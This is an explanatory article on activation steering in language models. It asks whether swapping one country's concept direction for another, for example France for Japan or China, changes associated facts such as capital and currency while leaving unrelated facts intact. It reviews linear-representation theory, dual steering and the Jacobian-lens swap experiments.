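# Whether steering along concept directions in language models changes associated and unrelated facts

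## Concept directions, steering, and which facts an edit should change

Steering changes what a language model writes by altering its internal vectors while it runs, leaving its trained weights unchanged. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure as choosing a concept, computing a vector that represents it, and adding that vector to the model's internal state at chosen layers. The concept can be a tone of voice, a language or a country.

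Researchers can check the effects of editing a country concept against known facts. Suppose they replace a model's internal representation of France with its representation of Japan. When asked for the capital of France, the model may now answer "Tokyo". It may or may not also give the yen as the currency and Japanese as the language, and it may or may not still answer unrelated questions correctly, such as the boiling point of water.

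### From tokens to the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given "The capital of France is", it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce longer text, a program picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. For each token the transformer keeps a vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Said and Shock (2026), in *Geometric Representations of African Languages*, worked with Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 60 layers and a residual stream of 5,376 numbers per token. The vector starts out as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned for that token. Each layer ℓ then makes two additions, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*,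 write in essence as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

m = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1})

h_ℓ = m + MLP_ℓ(m)

The attention step (Attn) brings in information from other tokens. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each token's vector separately and often supplies stored facts. Both steps add their output to the vector, so the residual stream at any layer is the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. An edit at a middle layer therefore stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. All later layers take the edit as part of their input, so it can affect many different answers.

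After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The vector's content changes considerably across the layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, describes the residual stream at the first layer as holding little more than the identity of the current token. When a prompt names France, a representation of France is therefore present almost from the start, but the layers have to produce one when the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of".

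### Finding a direction for a concept

A concept direction is a direction in the space of these vectors that researchers take to stand for a concept. The simplest way to find one is the difference of means:

v = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

Researchers can compute a concept direction by running the model on sentences that involve the concept and sentences that do not, recording the residual stream at a chosen layer, averaging the recordings for each set, and subtracting one average from the other. Features the two sets share, such as grammar or sentence length, roughly cancel.

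Said and Shock built directions for Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa in this way, using 200 pairs of English sentences per country. Each pair matches a sentence about the country's culture with a Western counterpart. They then added each direction at layer 24 while the model completed 40 prompts that did not name any of the countries. At the strengths they selected, the share of outputs that an automated judge attributed to the intended country was 63 to 81 percentage points higher than with random directions. Each direction clearly carries something about its country, but open-ended completions cannot show whether steering changes particular facts, because the prompts have no right or wrong answers.

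The "without" set determines what the direction represents. The Nigeria direction contains whatever separates sentences about Nigeria from sentences about the West, which can include dishes, city names and features that Nigeria shares with Ghana. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) subtracted a neutral baseline from sentences about Paris. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, some concept vectors come from the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept, minus the average over 100 other concepts. Researchers also take directions from sparse features, which a second network learns from the model's vectors, or from the Jacobian lens, which gives each vocabulary token a direction based on its average effect on later output.

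All these methods assume some form of the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction, the vector's component along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and moving the vector along it changes the model's behaviour to match. Formal versions also need a suitable measure of angle, the causal inner product. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and add that a direction that steers a concept need not be the model's only representation of it.

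### Four ways to edit the vector

Below, h is the residual-stream vector before the edit and h′ is the vector after it. A hat marks a unit vector, so h·v̂ is the component of h along v.

**Adding** pushes the vector towards the concept:

h′ = h + αv

The strength α is hard to set because the same value can produce a different relative change in the residual vector in each model. Wu and colleagues found that the length of the unscaled direction ranged from 12 to 27 percent of the residual vector's length across five sizes of the Qwen3 model. They therefore set the length of the added vector to a fixed fraction c of the residual vector's length, h′ = h + c‖h‖v̂. On that scale, the effect rises, peaks at a low to intermediate strength and then falls as stronger steering degrades the output.

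**Projecting out** removes the concept:

h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂

Removal sets the component along v to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) explains that adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, while removing it tests whether it is necessary. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, apply the removal at every layer and every token, so that no later layer can write the concept back in. The drawback of removal for a question about capitals is that it takes France away without substituting another country, so it does not determine which capital the model should name.

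**Swapping** does both:

h′ = h − (h·v̂_France)v̂_France + βv̂_Japan

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) sets the strength β from the model's state on a partner prompt that requires the new concept. The same study also tested each half of the swap alone, and the full replacement produced the highest rate of clean swaps in all five models. If the two directions overlap, adding Japan restores a little of France. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* avoids this by writing the part of h that lies in the plane of the two directions as a·v_France + b·v_Japan and exchanging the two coefficients, leaving the rest of the vector unchanged. Loftus, Gandikota and Troitskii (2024), in *Steering*, explain a cruder method that moves each vector carrying the old concept by the difference between the two concepts' means, so every such vector moves by the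 same amount, however much France it contained.

**Copying from another prompt**, or the interchange intervention, takes the new value from a real run of the model:

h′ = h + P(h* − h)

Here h* is the vector from the second prompt, say "Tokyo is a large city", and P selects the part to copy. If P selects everything, h* replaces h. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, prefer this operation because no input would ever produce most of the values one could write into a model. But a whole vector from "Tokyo" carries everything the model has computed about Tokyo at that point, not just its country.

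### Which facts should follow

Researchers who edit a model's weights faced the question of which facts an edit should change before those who steer. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) points out that an edit moving Rome from Italy to France should also change the Colosseum's country and the language people speak in Rome. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the facts around each edit into a set to update and a set to preserve, and reports a rate for each. The positive ripple rate is the share of the facts to update for which the model gives the right new answer. The negative ripple rate is the share of the facts to preserve that the model had right before the edit and gets wrong after it.

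Which facts should change depends on what the edit means. In an entity replacement, Japan replaces France, so the capital, language, continent and currency should all change to Japan's. In an attribute change, the entity stays the same but one of its properties changes, such as Paris now being in Japan. The currency in Paris would then arguably be the yen, but the language is much less clear. Parisians would still speak French if Japan had acquired the city last year, but would presumably speak Japanese if it had always been a Japanese city.

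Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) call this the problem of many possible worlds in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*. For example, learning that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots leaves open whether both are American, both Canadian or both something else. They also describe a problem of missing context, in which an edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" comes with no source, evidence or conversation to help interpret it. A steering vector provides even less context because it is not a sentence.

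Benchmark designers disagree about whether changing a city's country should also change its language. Cohen and colleagues expect the language to change too, as in the case of Rome. *RAVEL*, which covers 3,552 cities among other entities, tests whether a city's attributes can be changed separately. If one copies the continent part of Tokyo's representation into a prompt about Paris, the model should say that Paris is in Asia and that people there speak French. Huang and colleagues average two scores, "cause", the rate at which the targeted attribute takes its new value, and "isolation", the rate at which the other attributes keep their old ones. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark for interpretability methods, applies the same design to a city's country, continent and language. If an edit moved Paris to Japan and the model then said that people there speak Japanese, the edit would meet Cohen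 and colleagues' criterion but fail in *MIB*.

Neither rule is a mistake. One tests whether the edited model describes a coherent world, and the other tests whether researchers have found a part of the vector that holds the country and nothing else. But *RAVEL* acknowledges that country and continent are awkward to separate. A city's country entails its continent, though not the other way round, and there may be no edit that scores perfectly on both requirements. Entity replacement avoids most of this problem because the correct answers after the edit are the facts about Japan.

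| Class of fact | Example question | Before the edit | After France becomes Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name itself | Which country is this? | France | Japan |
| Associated facts | Its capital, language, currency and continent? | Paris, French, euro, Europe | Tokyo, Japanese, yen, Asia |
| Unrelated facts | Boiling point of water at sea level? Capital of Germany? | 100 °C, Berlin | 100 °C, Berlin |

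The choice of countries also affects which questions can detect a replacement. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the euro as the currency of France, Germany and Spain, so a question about currency could not detect a replacement among those three. France and Japan differ on all four associated facts in the table.

A model could pass the first row and fail the second by naming Japan as the country but keeping Paris as its capital, in which case the edit would have changed little more than a label. It could also pass both rows and fail the third, for instance by giving Tokyo as the capital of Germany, because the edit pushes Japan into every answer. A study that measures only one row cannot distinguish these cases. Wu and colleagues score their Paris direction by how much it raises the probability of Paris words over Tokyo words,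 which is close to testing the name alone. They also show a neutral story that shifts towards the Eiffel Tower under steering and stays fluent, which suggests association but does not test any fact. Yu and colleagues, whose directions concern truth rather than places, address the third row by penalising a direction for changing the model's 30-token continuations of general instructions.

### Two explanations of a changed answer

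Suppose that after the swap a model completes "The currency of France is" with "yen". Later layers may have taken Japan as their input and retrieved its currency, as they would for a prompt about Japan. Or the edit may have raised the scores of words associated with the name Japan, such as "yen", "Tokyo" and "Japanese", and the word "currency" in the prompt favoured "yen" among them.

The second explanation has a basis in how models recall facts without steering. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, and traced its answers to individual attention heads, the units that make up the attention step. Some heads raise the scores of a subject's attributes whatever the question is. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of these heads still raises the score of "basketball". Another raises the scores of a country's name,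 currency and cities together. A second group of heads responds to the question and raises the scores of many answers of the right type, such as many capitals, mostly regardless of the subject. The correct answer scores highest because both groups raise its score. The paper reports preliminary signs that the second group depends more on the subject in larger models.

Models recall facts partly by raising the probability of particular words, so the two explanations are less distinct than they first appear. The distinction still matters for steering, because a direction built from sentences about Japan may already include information about the yen. Adding that direction could then raise the probability of "yen" directly, without the model retrieving the fact.

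*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* raises this objection to one of its own results. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8, but it answers 6 after spider is swapped for ant. The ant direction might simply have contained some "6". To check, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer directly across a set of such prompts. If the concept swaps worked only through a hidden answer, both kinds of swap should take effect at the same depth in the model. The concept swaps took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier. This supports the view that the model computed the answer from the swapped concept on those prompts, though the swap could still push the model directly toward the answer on others.

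Words in the prompt add another difficulty. After the edit, "The currency of France is" still contains the name France, which is a lexical cue (a word that could by itself produce "euro"). An implied prompt such as "The currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands is" removes the name, but "Eiffel Tower" is also a cue to France.

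## What the theory of linear representations predicts

Steering towards Japan can affect another concept if the two directions overlap, because a step along one is then partly a step along the other. Theories of linear representation give conditions under which concept directions do not overlap, and so predict when steering should leave the model's other answers unchanged. Most of this theory covers the last step of the computation, where the model turns its final vector into a probability for every token.

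### Separable concepts and the causal inner product

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gave the first formal statement of such conditions. It defines a concept by its counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ only in that concept. For example, the pairs for male⇒female include man and woman, and king and queen. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values has a suitable word. Male⇒female and English⇒French are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover the four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not separable, since a French word cannot also be Russian.

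The model's score for a token is the dot product λ·γ. Here λ is the final vector for the prompt, and γ is the token's unembedding vector, its row in the matrix that produces the scores. A concept W has a direction in this output space, γ̄_W, if the differences γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and so on all point the same way. A steering vector λ̄_W then has to meet two conditions, the second of them for every concept Z that is separable from W:

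λ̄_W·γ̄_W > 0

λ̄_W·γ̄_Z = 0

Adding cλ̄_W to λ does not change the log-odds between the two words of a Z pair, because the change is a multiple of c(λ̄_W·γ̄_Z), which is zero. Steering from male to female should therefore make "queen" more likely relative to "king" but leave the odds of "King" against "king" unchanged.

To find such a vector, researchers need to know which output directions count as perpendicular, and the ordinary dot product does not settle this. One could stretch and shear all the unembedding vectors, apply the opposite transformation to the final vectors, and get a model with different angles but identical probabilities. Park, Choe and Veitch therefore define a causal inner product as one that makes separable concepts perpendicular. To derive a formula for it, they assume that if one draws a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French gives almost no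 information about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The inner product and the steering vector are then

⟨a, b⟩_C = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

λ̄_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄_W

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors across the whole vocabulary. With this choice, λ̄_W·γ̄_Z equals ⟨γ̄_W, γ̄_Z⟩_C, which is zero for separable concepts.

A test of the prediction used the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 and 15 sentence openings, such as "Long live the", for which the model's most likely next word was "king". Adding the male⇒female vector raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and left those of "King" over "king" roughly unchanged. A lower-case⇒upper-case vector raised the log-odds of "King" over "king" and left those of "queen" over "king" roughly unchanged, and a French⇒Spanish vector changed neither. The theorem predicts these results, but they concern only the odds within a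 chosen set of words, which can stay the same while some other word becomes the most likely. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely next word was "her", which is ungrammatical there, at a middle strength of the male⇒female vector, and "woman" at higher strengths.

Park, Choe and Veitch also computed the causal inner product between 27 concept directions and found most values close to zero. This is weaker evidence than the steering test. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this line of work, reports that the same orthogonality appears almost everywhere, including where it should not. This may be partly due to the number of dimensions. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size of this model's vectors, typically have a cosine of about 0.016. Most of the separable concepts were also nearly perpendicular under the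 ordinary dot product in LLaMA-2, but in Gemma-2B they were nearly perpendicular only under the causal inner product.

### Whether country and currency are separable

Suppose one concept is France⇒Japan and the other is euro⇒yen. They are separable only if a suitable word exists for every combination, including France with the yen. No word fits that combination because France does not use the yen, so the concepts are not separable and the theorem does not predict whether the currency will stay the euro or change to the yen. Country and continent are not separable either, which is why *RAVEL* has trouble separating them.

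The theory does give a prediction if we describe the same words differently. Let one concept be the country, France or Japan, and the other the kind of answer, capital or currency. The four combinations are "Paris", "Tokyo", "euro" and "yen", so these concepts are separable. If the country has a direction in the output space, steering along it should favour "Tokyo" over "Paris" and "yen" over "euro", without affecting whether the model answers with a capital or a currency. This is the desired result when Japan replaces France. But the prediction holds only if γ(Tokyo) − γ(Paris) and γ(yen) − γ(euro) are parallel, which the theory does not guarantee.

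Park, Choe and Veitch did not test this. Their nearest concept is country⇒capital, with 15 pairs such as Austria and Vienna, whose differences aligned with one another far better than those of random word pairs. But that direction leads from a country's name to its capital, not from one country to another. If the differences had the same direction and length, Tokyo − Japan = Paris − France, which rearranges to Tokyo − Paris = Japan − France, so the step from France to Japan would also lead from Paris to Tokyo. The definition lets the lengths differ, however. None of the 27 concepts involves currencies.

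Some country pairs cannot meet the definition. For France⇒Germany, the currency word is "euro" on both sides, so the difference is zero and has no direction. The theorem also doesn't cover unrelated facts such as the boiling point of water, because "100" has no separate French and Japanese versions.

Later papers found further limits. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that the method handles only concepts with two values and pairs of single tokens, and that one pair can stand for several concepts. The pair Paris and Tokyo could represent France⇒Japan or Europe⇒Asia. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that some features, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, have no natural opposite to pair with. Country poses a related problem because it has around 200 values. Park et al.,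 in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to such cases by giving each value its own vector, so that a category forms a polytope with one corner per value. They estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3. The critique found such polytopes, among other structures, practically everywhere.

### How much leaks between two directions

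When two concept directions overlap, steering along one also moves the model's vector along the other. For example, a unit vector u for Japan and a unit vector w for food might have a cosine of 0.3 if the sentences used to find u often mentioned Japanese dishes. A step of size 4 along u would then move the model's vector by 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 along w. Doubling the step doubles both movements, so changing the step size cannot improve their ratio.

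To keep steering along u from also moving the activation along w, we can subtract from u its component along w, which leaves u − 0.3w. A step of 4 times this vector moves the activation only 4 × (1 − 0.09) = 3.64 along u. Dividing the vector by 0.91 restores the full movement of 4 but makes the step slightly longer.

| Step | Shift along u (Japan) | Shift along w (food) | Length of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
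| 4u | 4 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 4(u − 0.3w) | 3.64 | 0 | 3.82 |
| 4(u − 0.3w)/0.91 | 4 | 0 | 4.19 |

*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) applies the same correction to any number of directions. The method puts the dot products between all the directions in a matrix G, then multiplies the requested shifts by G⁻¹ to get the amount of each direction to add. In the example, a request for 4 along u and 0 along w becomes 4.40u − 1.32w, which is the last row of the table. The paper's directions, for values such as social justice in answers about climate policy, overlapped much more than u and w, with cosines of 0.70 to 0.85 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At a cosine of 0.7, a step of 4 along one direction also causes a shift of 2.8 along the other, and the corrected step has length 5.6.

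The correction exactly cancels movement along the directions for other values, but its effect on the text is much less exact. On 200 questions put to a smaller Llama model, judges compared steered answers with unsteered ones. The steered answer emphasised the requested value more in 55.2 percent of comparisons before the correction and 56.8 percent after it. For values that nobody had requested, the rate fell from 49.4 to 42.9 percent. Since 50 percent means no change, the correction mostly pushed the other values below their starting level. One likely reason is that the directions that best detect a value are not the ones that steer it. Pan and colleagues found cosines of only 0.01 to 0.09 between detecting and steering directions. The model may therefore write more about food than before even when steering causes no movement along a direction for food.

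With countries, it is also unclear which overlaps to remove. An overlap between Japan and food is a side effect, and an overlap between Japan and the output direction for the word "yen" might be one too, since it would produce the right currency without the model having looked it up. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) describes a case of this kind, in which a vector for drawing analogies contained part of the output direction for the word "Imagine". At high strengths the model repeated that word endlessly. Projecting out the word's direction reduced these failures by 75 to 92 percent and kept the steering effect. This shortened the vector by only 1 to 5 percent, which the paper takes as confirmation that the vector mostly carries meaning and not a trigger for a word. But the small change in length is weak evidence for that, because removing an overlap with a cosine of 0.3 shortens a vector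 by just 4.6 percent, and in the example above that overlap was large enough to leak 1.2 out of 4.

### Dual steering

An unrelated word can gain probability even if steering leaves its score alone. Suppose that after "He is my" the model gives "father" a score of 2, "mother" −2 and "friend" 1, and that steering towards female lowers the first score and raises the second by equal amounts. The softmax function then gives these probabilities:

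| | father | mother | friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 72% | 1% | 27% |
| Scores moved by 2 | 21% | 21% | 58% |
| Scores moved by 4 | 1% | 72% | 27% |

Halfway through the edit, "friend" is the most likely word, although its score hasn't changed. Its probability rises because the scores of "father" and "mother" are both low at that point and the probabilities have to add up to one. A better edit would keep "friend" at 27 percent throughout and move probability only from "father" to "mother".

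Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, propose dual steering as a way to do this. They start from a linear probe, a direction β such that β·λ determines how likely the model is to express the concept. Ordinary steering adds β to the final vector λ. Dual steering instead adds it to φ(λ), the average of all the unembedding vectors weighted by their current probabilities:

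ordinary: λ_t = λ_0 + tβ

dual: φ(λ_t) = φ(λ_0) + tβ

In practice, the method moves λ in many small steps. Each step solves (Cov[γ | λ] + αI)v = β for the direction v and moves λ along it, with a small constant α to keep the equation solvable. The 2023 formula also multiplies by an inverse covariance, but that covariance is fixed and gives every word in the vocabulary equal weight. The new method weights words by their current probabilities, so the direction depends on the prompt and changes during steering.

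By Theorem 3.1 of the paper, dual steering finds the final vector that changes the model's predictions least among all those that reach a chosen value of the probe, β·λ = c. The change is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P_before ‖ P_after). Under a further assumption, dual steering also minimises the change in the off-target distribution, which gives the total probability of each counterfactual pair and the probability of each neutral word, such as "friend". The proof splits the total divergence into a part for the concept and a part for everything else. The first part is the same for every vector with the chosen probe value, so minimising the total minimises the second part.

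The theorem assumes that the probe correctly predicts the concept's probability for every final vector, including vectors that no prompt would produce. It also assumes that the odds between the two words are the same in every pair. For example, if steering makes "mother" three times as likely as "father", then it must also make "queen" three times as likely as "king" in the same context. Park, Nief and colleagues acknowledge that real probes do not strictly meet the first assumption and that the second may not always hold.

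They compared the two methods on Gemma-3-4B, using three changes of verb form and a change from English to French, and on an image-and-text model. Dual steering disturbed the off-target distribution less on all three of their measures. In one example, ordinary steering of a verb towards its third-person form raised the probability of the unrelated word "to" along the way, while dual steering moved probability directly from "maintain" to "maintains". The paper shows the improvement as curves and gives no single overall figure. When the steering direction was a plain difference of means, ordinary steering often preserved the off-target probabilities well too, though it could still change the ranking of the words. Many researchers find country directions this way, so they may gain less from dual steering than the paper's most striking examples suggest.

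The researcher's most important choice in applying the theorem to countries is which counterfactual pairs to list, because that determines whether the currency should change with the country. If the only pair is France and Japan, then "yen" and "Tokyo" are neutral words, and the best edit by this standard raises their probabilities as little as possible. If the list also contains Paris and Tokyo, and euro and yen, those words are part of the target. The off-target distribution covers only the next word after a single prompt, so a perfect score after "The capital of France is" would not show whether the edit changed the model's answer to a question about boiling water.

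### When the same direction works on one prompt and fails on another

Both theories assume that a good enough direction exists. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, argue that some interference is unavoidable. A space with d dimensions has room for at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so if a model has more independent concepts than dimensions, some of their directions must overlap. The overlaps could still be small, because a space with thousands of dimensions can hold far more than d nearly perpendicular directions.

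The hypothesis keeps the idea that each concept has a direction, and drops the requirement that separable concepts be perpendicular. For a given prompt, let v_d be the difference between the model's current vector and one that would express the target concept fluently. This difference is the axis of the cylinder. It is a sum of contributions from many concepts, whose sideways parts cancel. A general steering vector, which researchers average over many prompts, will not match the axis exactly:

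v = v_axis + v_⊥ + ε

The first part moves the model towards the concept. The second pushes it sideways within a plane perpendicular to the axis, and ε is a remainder assumed to be unimportant. In some sectors of the plane, the sideways push brings out the target concept sooner, while in others it strengthens competing concepts and delays or blocks the target. Many different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same v_d, so according to the theory, the sector a prompt will fall into cannot be predicted from v_d or v.

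Gao and colleagues tested this with 100 concepts from text, code and mathematics on Gemma-2B and LLaMA2-7B, and repeated the main tests on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. When they shrank the sideways part of the steering vector, the target concept appeared later, but the output also broke down later. They then applied the same steering vector to each prompt and recorded the strength at which a concept first appeared. Prompts with similar axes did not respond at similar strengths (the correlation was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero).

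That result supports the claim that success on one prompt is a poor predictor of success on another, even a similar one. It is weaker evidence for the cylinder, because noisy measurements or a poor measure of similarity would also give a correlation near zero. A separate experiment mapped how well different vectors produced a target sentence. Changing the angle around the axis changed the average loss by 0.51, compared with 0.07 around a randomly chosen axis, so the sectors seem to exist. But moving along the axis changed the loss by 6.05, about twelve times as much. The theory's formula for how easily a prompt responds is proportional to sinᵐθ cosⁿθ, where θ is the angle between v and the axis. This is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the theory, because the formula gives zero for a vector exactly on the axis, which the theory elsewhere treats as ideal.

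If the hypothesis is right, a vector from France to Japan could change the model's answer about the capital but not its answer about the currency, simply because the two questions are different prompts. Researchers who ask each question only once could mistake this for evidence that the model stores the two facts separately. Asking each question in many wordings would make this mistake less likely.

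### Facts that later layers supply

A later layer can still look up Japan's currency after an edit at a middle layer. Park, Choe and Veitch and Park, Nief and colleagues edit the final vector, after all the layers have finished, so their experiments cannot detect this. An edit there can produce "yen" only by raising the word's score directly. Both groups leave the middle layers to future research.

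*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to those layers. It uses the Jacobian J, a matrix that describes how a small change at the edited layer alters the final vector. The KL divergence between the predictions before and after an edit δ is then approximately ½δᵀGδ, where G = JᵀHJ and H is the covariance of the unembedding vectors under the current prediction. The method picks the edit that achieves a given change in the concept with the smallest such divergence. On GPT-2 Small, for an equal change in the concept, it lowered the off-target divergence by median factors of 1.4 to 6.5 against five existing methods, and by 1.3 against a simplified version of itself. In the early and middle layers of two 8-billion-parameter models, the factors were 1.8 to 3.6. It did better than the standard difference-of-means method in about 70 percent of cases.

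In principle, the Jacobian includes any later computation that turns Japan into yen. But it describes small changes, and replacing one country with another may be a large one. An MLP might not respond until the Japan component passes some threshold, and a Jacobian computed before that point would show no effect on the currency. On the two larger models, Wang and colleagues compute the Jacobian once and reuse it for every step, so they would miss a lookup that began partway through. They also tested only verb forms, such as "run" and "runs", which don't require stored facts.

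Gao and colleagues steered at middle layers, but their cylindrical theory merges everything after the edit into a single space in which each point corresponds to an output. Their automated judge checked whether the text was coherent and related to the target concept, but not whether it was accurate. A readable answer that mentioned Tokyo and sushi would pass both checks even if the model couldn't name the right currency.

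Researchers could test for a lookup by removing the output direction for "yen" from a Japan vector and using the result to edit a middle layer. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the edit itself would add almost nothing to the score for "yen". If the model still answered "yen", some later layer must have contributed it. None of these theoretical papers includes such a test.

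## Swapping one country's direction for another's

Researchers can test whether later layers look up a country's facts by changing the country partway through the model and then asking several questions about it. Anthropic researchers did this with the company's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). They made the same swap from France to China in prompts such as "the capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of". The model answered "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia".

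### How the Jacobian lens finds a direction

The directions for these swaps come from the Jacobian lens (J-lens). Like *FishBack*, it uses the Jacobian, but it does not compute one for the prompt it is about to edit. It averages the Jacobian over 1,000 passages of ordinary text, over every token t where the layer-ℓ vector could change, and over every token t′ from t onwards where the final vector could respond:

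J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Including later tokens matters because a model often computes something well before outputting it. Averaging over many passages removes effects that a vector has in only one context, such as making "China" more likely because the sentence is about porcelain.

The next step connects this matrix to words. If γ_w is the unembedding vector of a token w, a vector h at layer ℓ contributes on average about γ_w·(J_ℓh) to the token's score, leaving out some rescaling. This equals (J_ℓᵀγ_w)·h, so the token's direction at layer ℓ is

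v_w = J_ℓᵀγ_w

On average, a small push along v_China raises the score of "China", now or later in the text, more than an equal push in any other direction. Ranking all tokens by v_w·h gives a list of the words that the vector h makes the model more likely to say. In Claude, these lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. After that they contain words for concepts the model is working with, until the last few layers, where they contain the next word of the output.

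An average of many matrices need not resemble any one of them. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, illustrate this with four open models and work out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length one, they show that

‖J_ℓv‖ = a(v) ρ_τ(v) ρ_c(v)

Here a(v) is the average size of the effect that a push along v has on the final vectors. The factor ρ_τ(v) is the share of this effect that remains after averaging over later tokens, and ρ_c(v) is the share of the remainder left after also averaging over contexts. The lens therefore favours directions with large effects that stay the same from word to word and from passage to passage. Countries seem likely to meet these conditions because a passage about France usually stays about France for a while. The lens is less suited to concepts whose role depends heavily on context.

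The swap exchanges the amounts of v_France and v_China in h. To find these amounts, the researchers put the two directions side by side in a matrix V and compute c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. The edited vector is then

h′ = h + αV(σ(c) − c)

The function σ exchanges the entries of c, and α sets the strength of the swap. If h contains 5 units of France and 1 of China, a swap at α = 1 leaves 1 unit of France and 5 of China. At α = 2, the change doubles, leaving −3 units of France and 9 of China, so the China component is larger than the original France component.

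### One swap and several questions

Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), lists currency as a fourth question about France. After the swap, the model answered "Yuan". The edit was the same for every question and covered every token across a band of middle layers.

The researchers then repeated the test with countries, months, animals and number words, using four concepts and four questions for each category. They tested each of the 16 questions with all 12 ordered swaps within its category, such as France to China and China to France, for a total of 192 trials. A swap counted as a success if the right answer for the new concept became the model's most likely next word. This happened in 76 trials, and in 101 at double strength.

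The totals combine four kinds of concept with very different success rates. At ordinary strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps (88%) succeeded and none of the 48 number swaps did, so the other 34 successes came from the 96 swaps of months and animals. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, treats the overall rate as meaningful evidence that different computations reuse one representation, but not as evidence of perfect control.

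Only six country swaps failed, so each question must have succeeded in at least six of its 12 swaps. Currency was presumably one of the four questions, as it was in the France example. If so, the currency answer changed with the country at least half the time, and probably more often.

When a swap of any kind failed, the model usually gave the correct answer for the original concept, and the answer for the new one often appeared further down its ranking. Most failures therefore seem to come from edits that were too weak. The researchers could largely predict failures from the cosine between the residual stream and the original concept's direction in the unedited run. This cosine was highest for countries and lowest for number words. Claude may handle small numbers in some other way, or represent them along directions that the lens does not find.

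Anthropic argues that if Claude stored a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap would have changed at most one answer. This is good evidence that Claude uses a common direction to answer the questions. But a J-lens direction is an average over many contexts, so it could combine several copies that Claude uses for different questions, and one swap would then change all of those copies.

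### Countries that the prompt only implies

The prompts in these tests contain the country's name, whereas in a two-hop question the model has to infer the intermediate concept. The researchers wrote 50 two-hop prompts and replaced each intermediate concept with a random alternative of the same kind. The right answer for the replacement became the most likely next word in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and in 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

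They also tried directions from two older methods. The logit lens uses a token's unembedding vector unchanged at every layer, which amounts to replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix. The tuned lens trains a separate map for each layer to predict the model's final output. On all three models, swaps along J-lens directions changed the answer considerably more often than swaps along directions from either older method. The success of a swap therefore depends heavily on which method produced the direction labeled "France".

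### Whether the direction already contains the answer

The objection to the swap of spider for ant applies to countries too, since the China direction could already point partly towards "Beijing". Nothing in the definition of the lens prevents this. The dot product of the two directions is

v_China·v_Beijing = γ_Chinaᵀ J_ℓ J_ℓᵀ γ_Beijing

and this is zero only by coincidence.

In the depth test on Sonnet 4.5, concept swaps took effect at earlier layers than direct swaps of the answer, so a leaked answer is unlikely to explain most of the effect. However, the test covers only the trials in which the concept swap succeeded, and some of the push towards "Beijing" could still come from overlap in the later layers, in addition to a genuine lookup.

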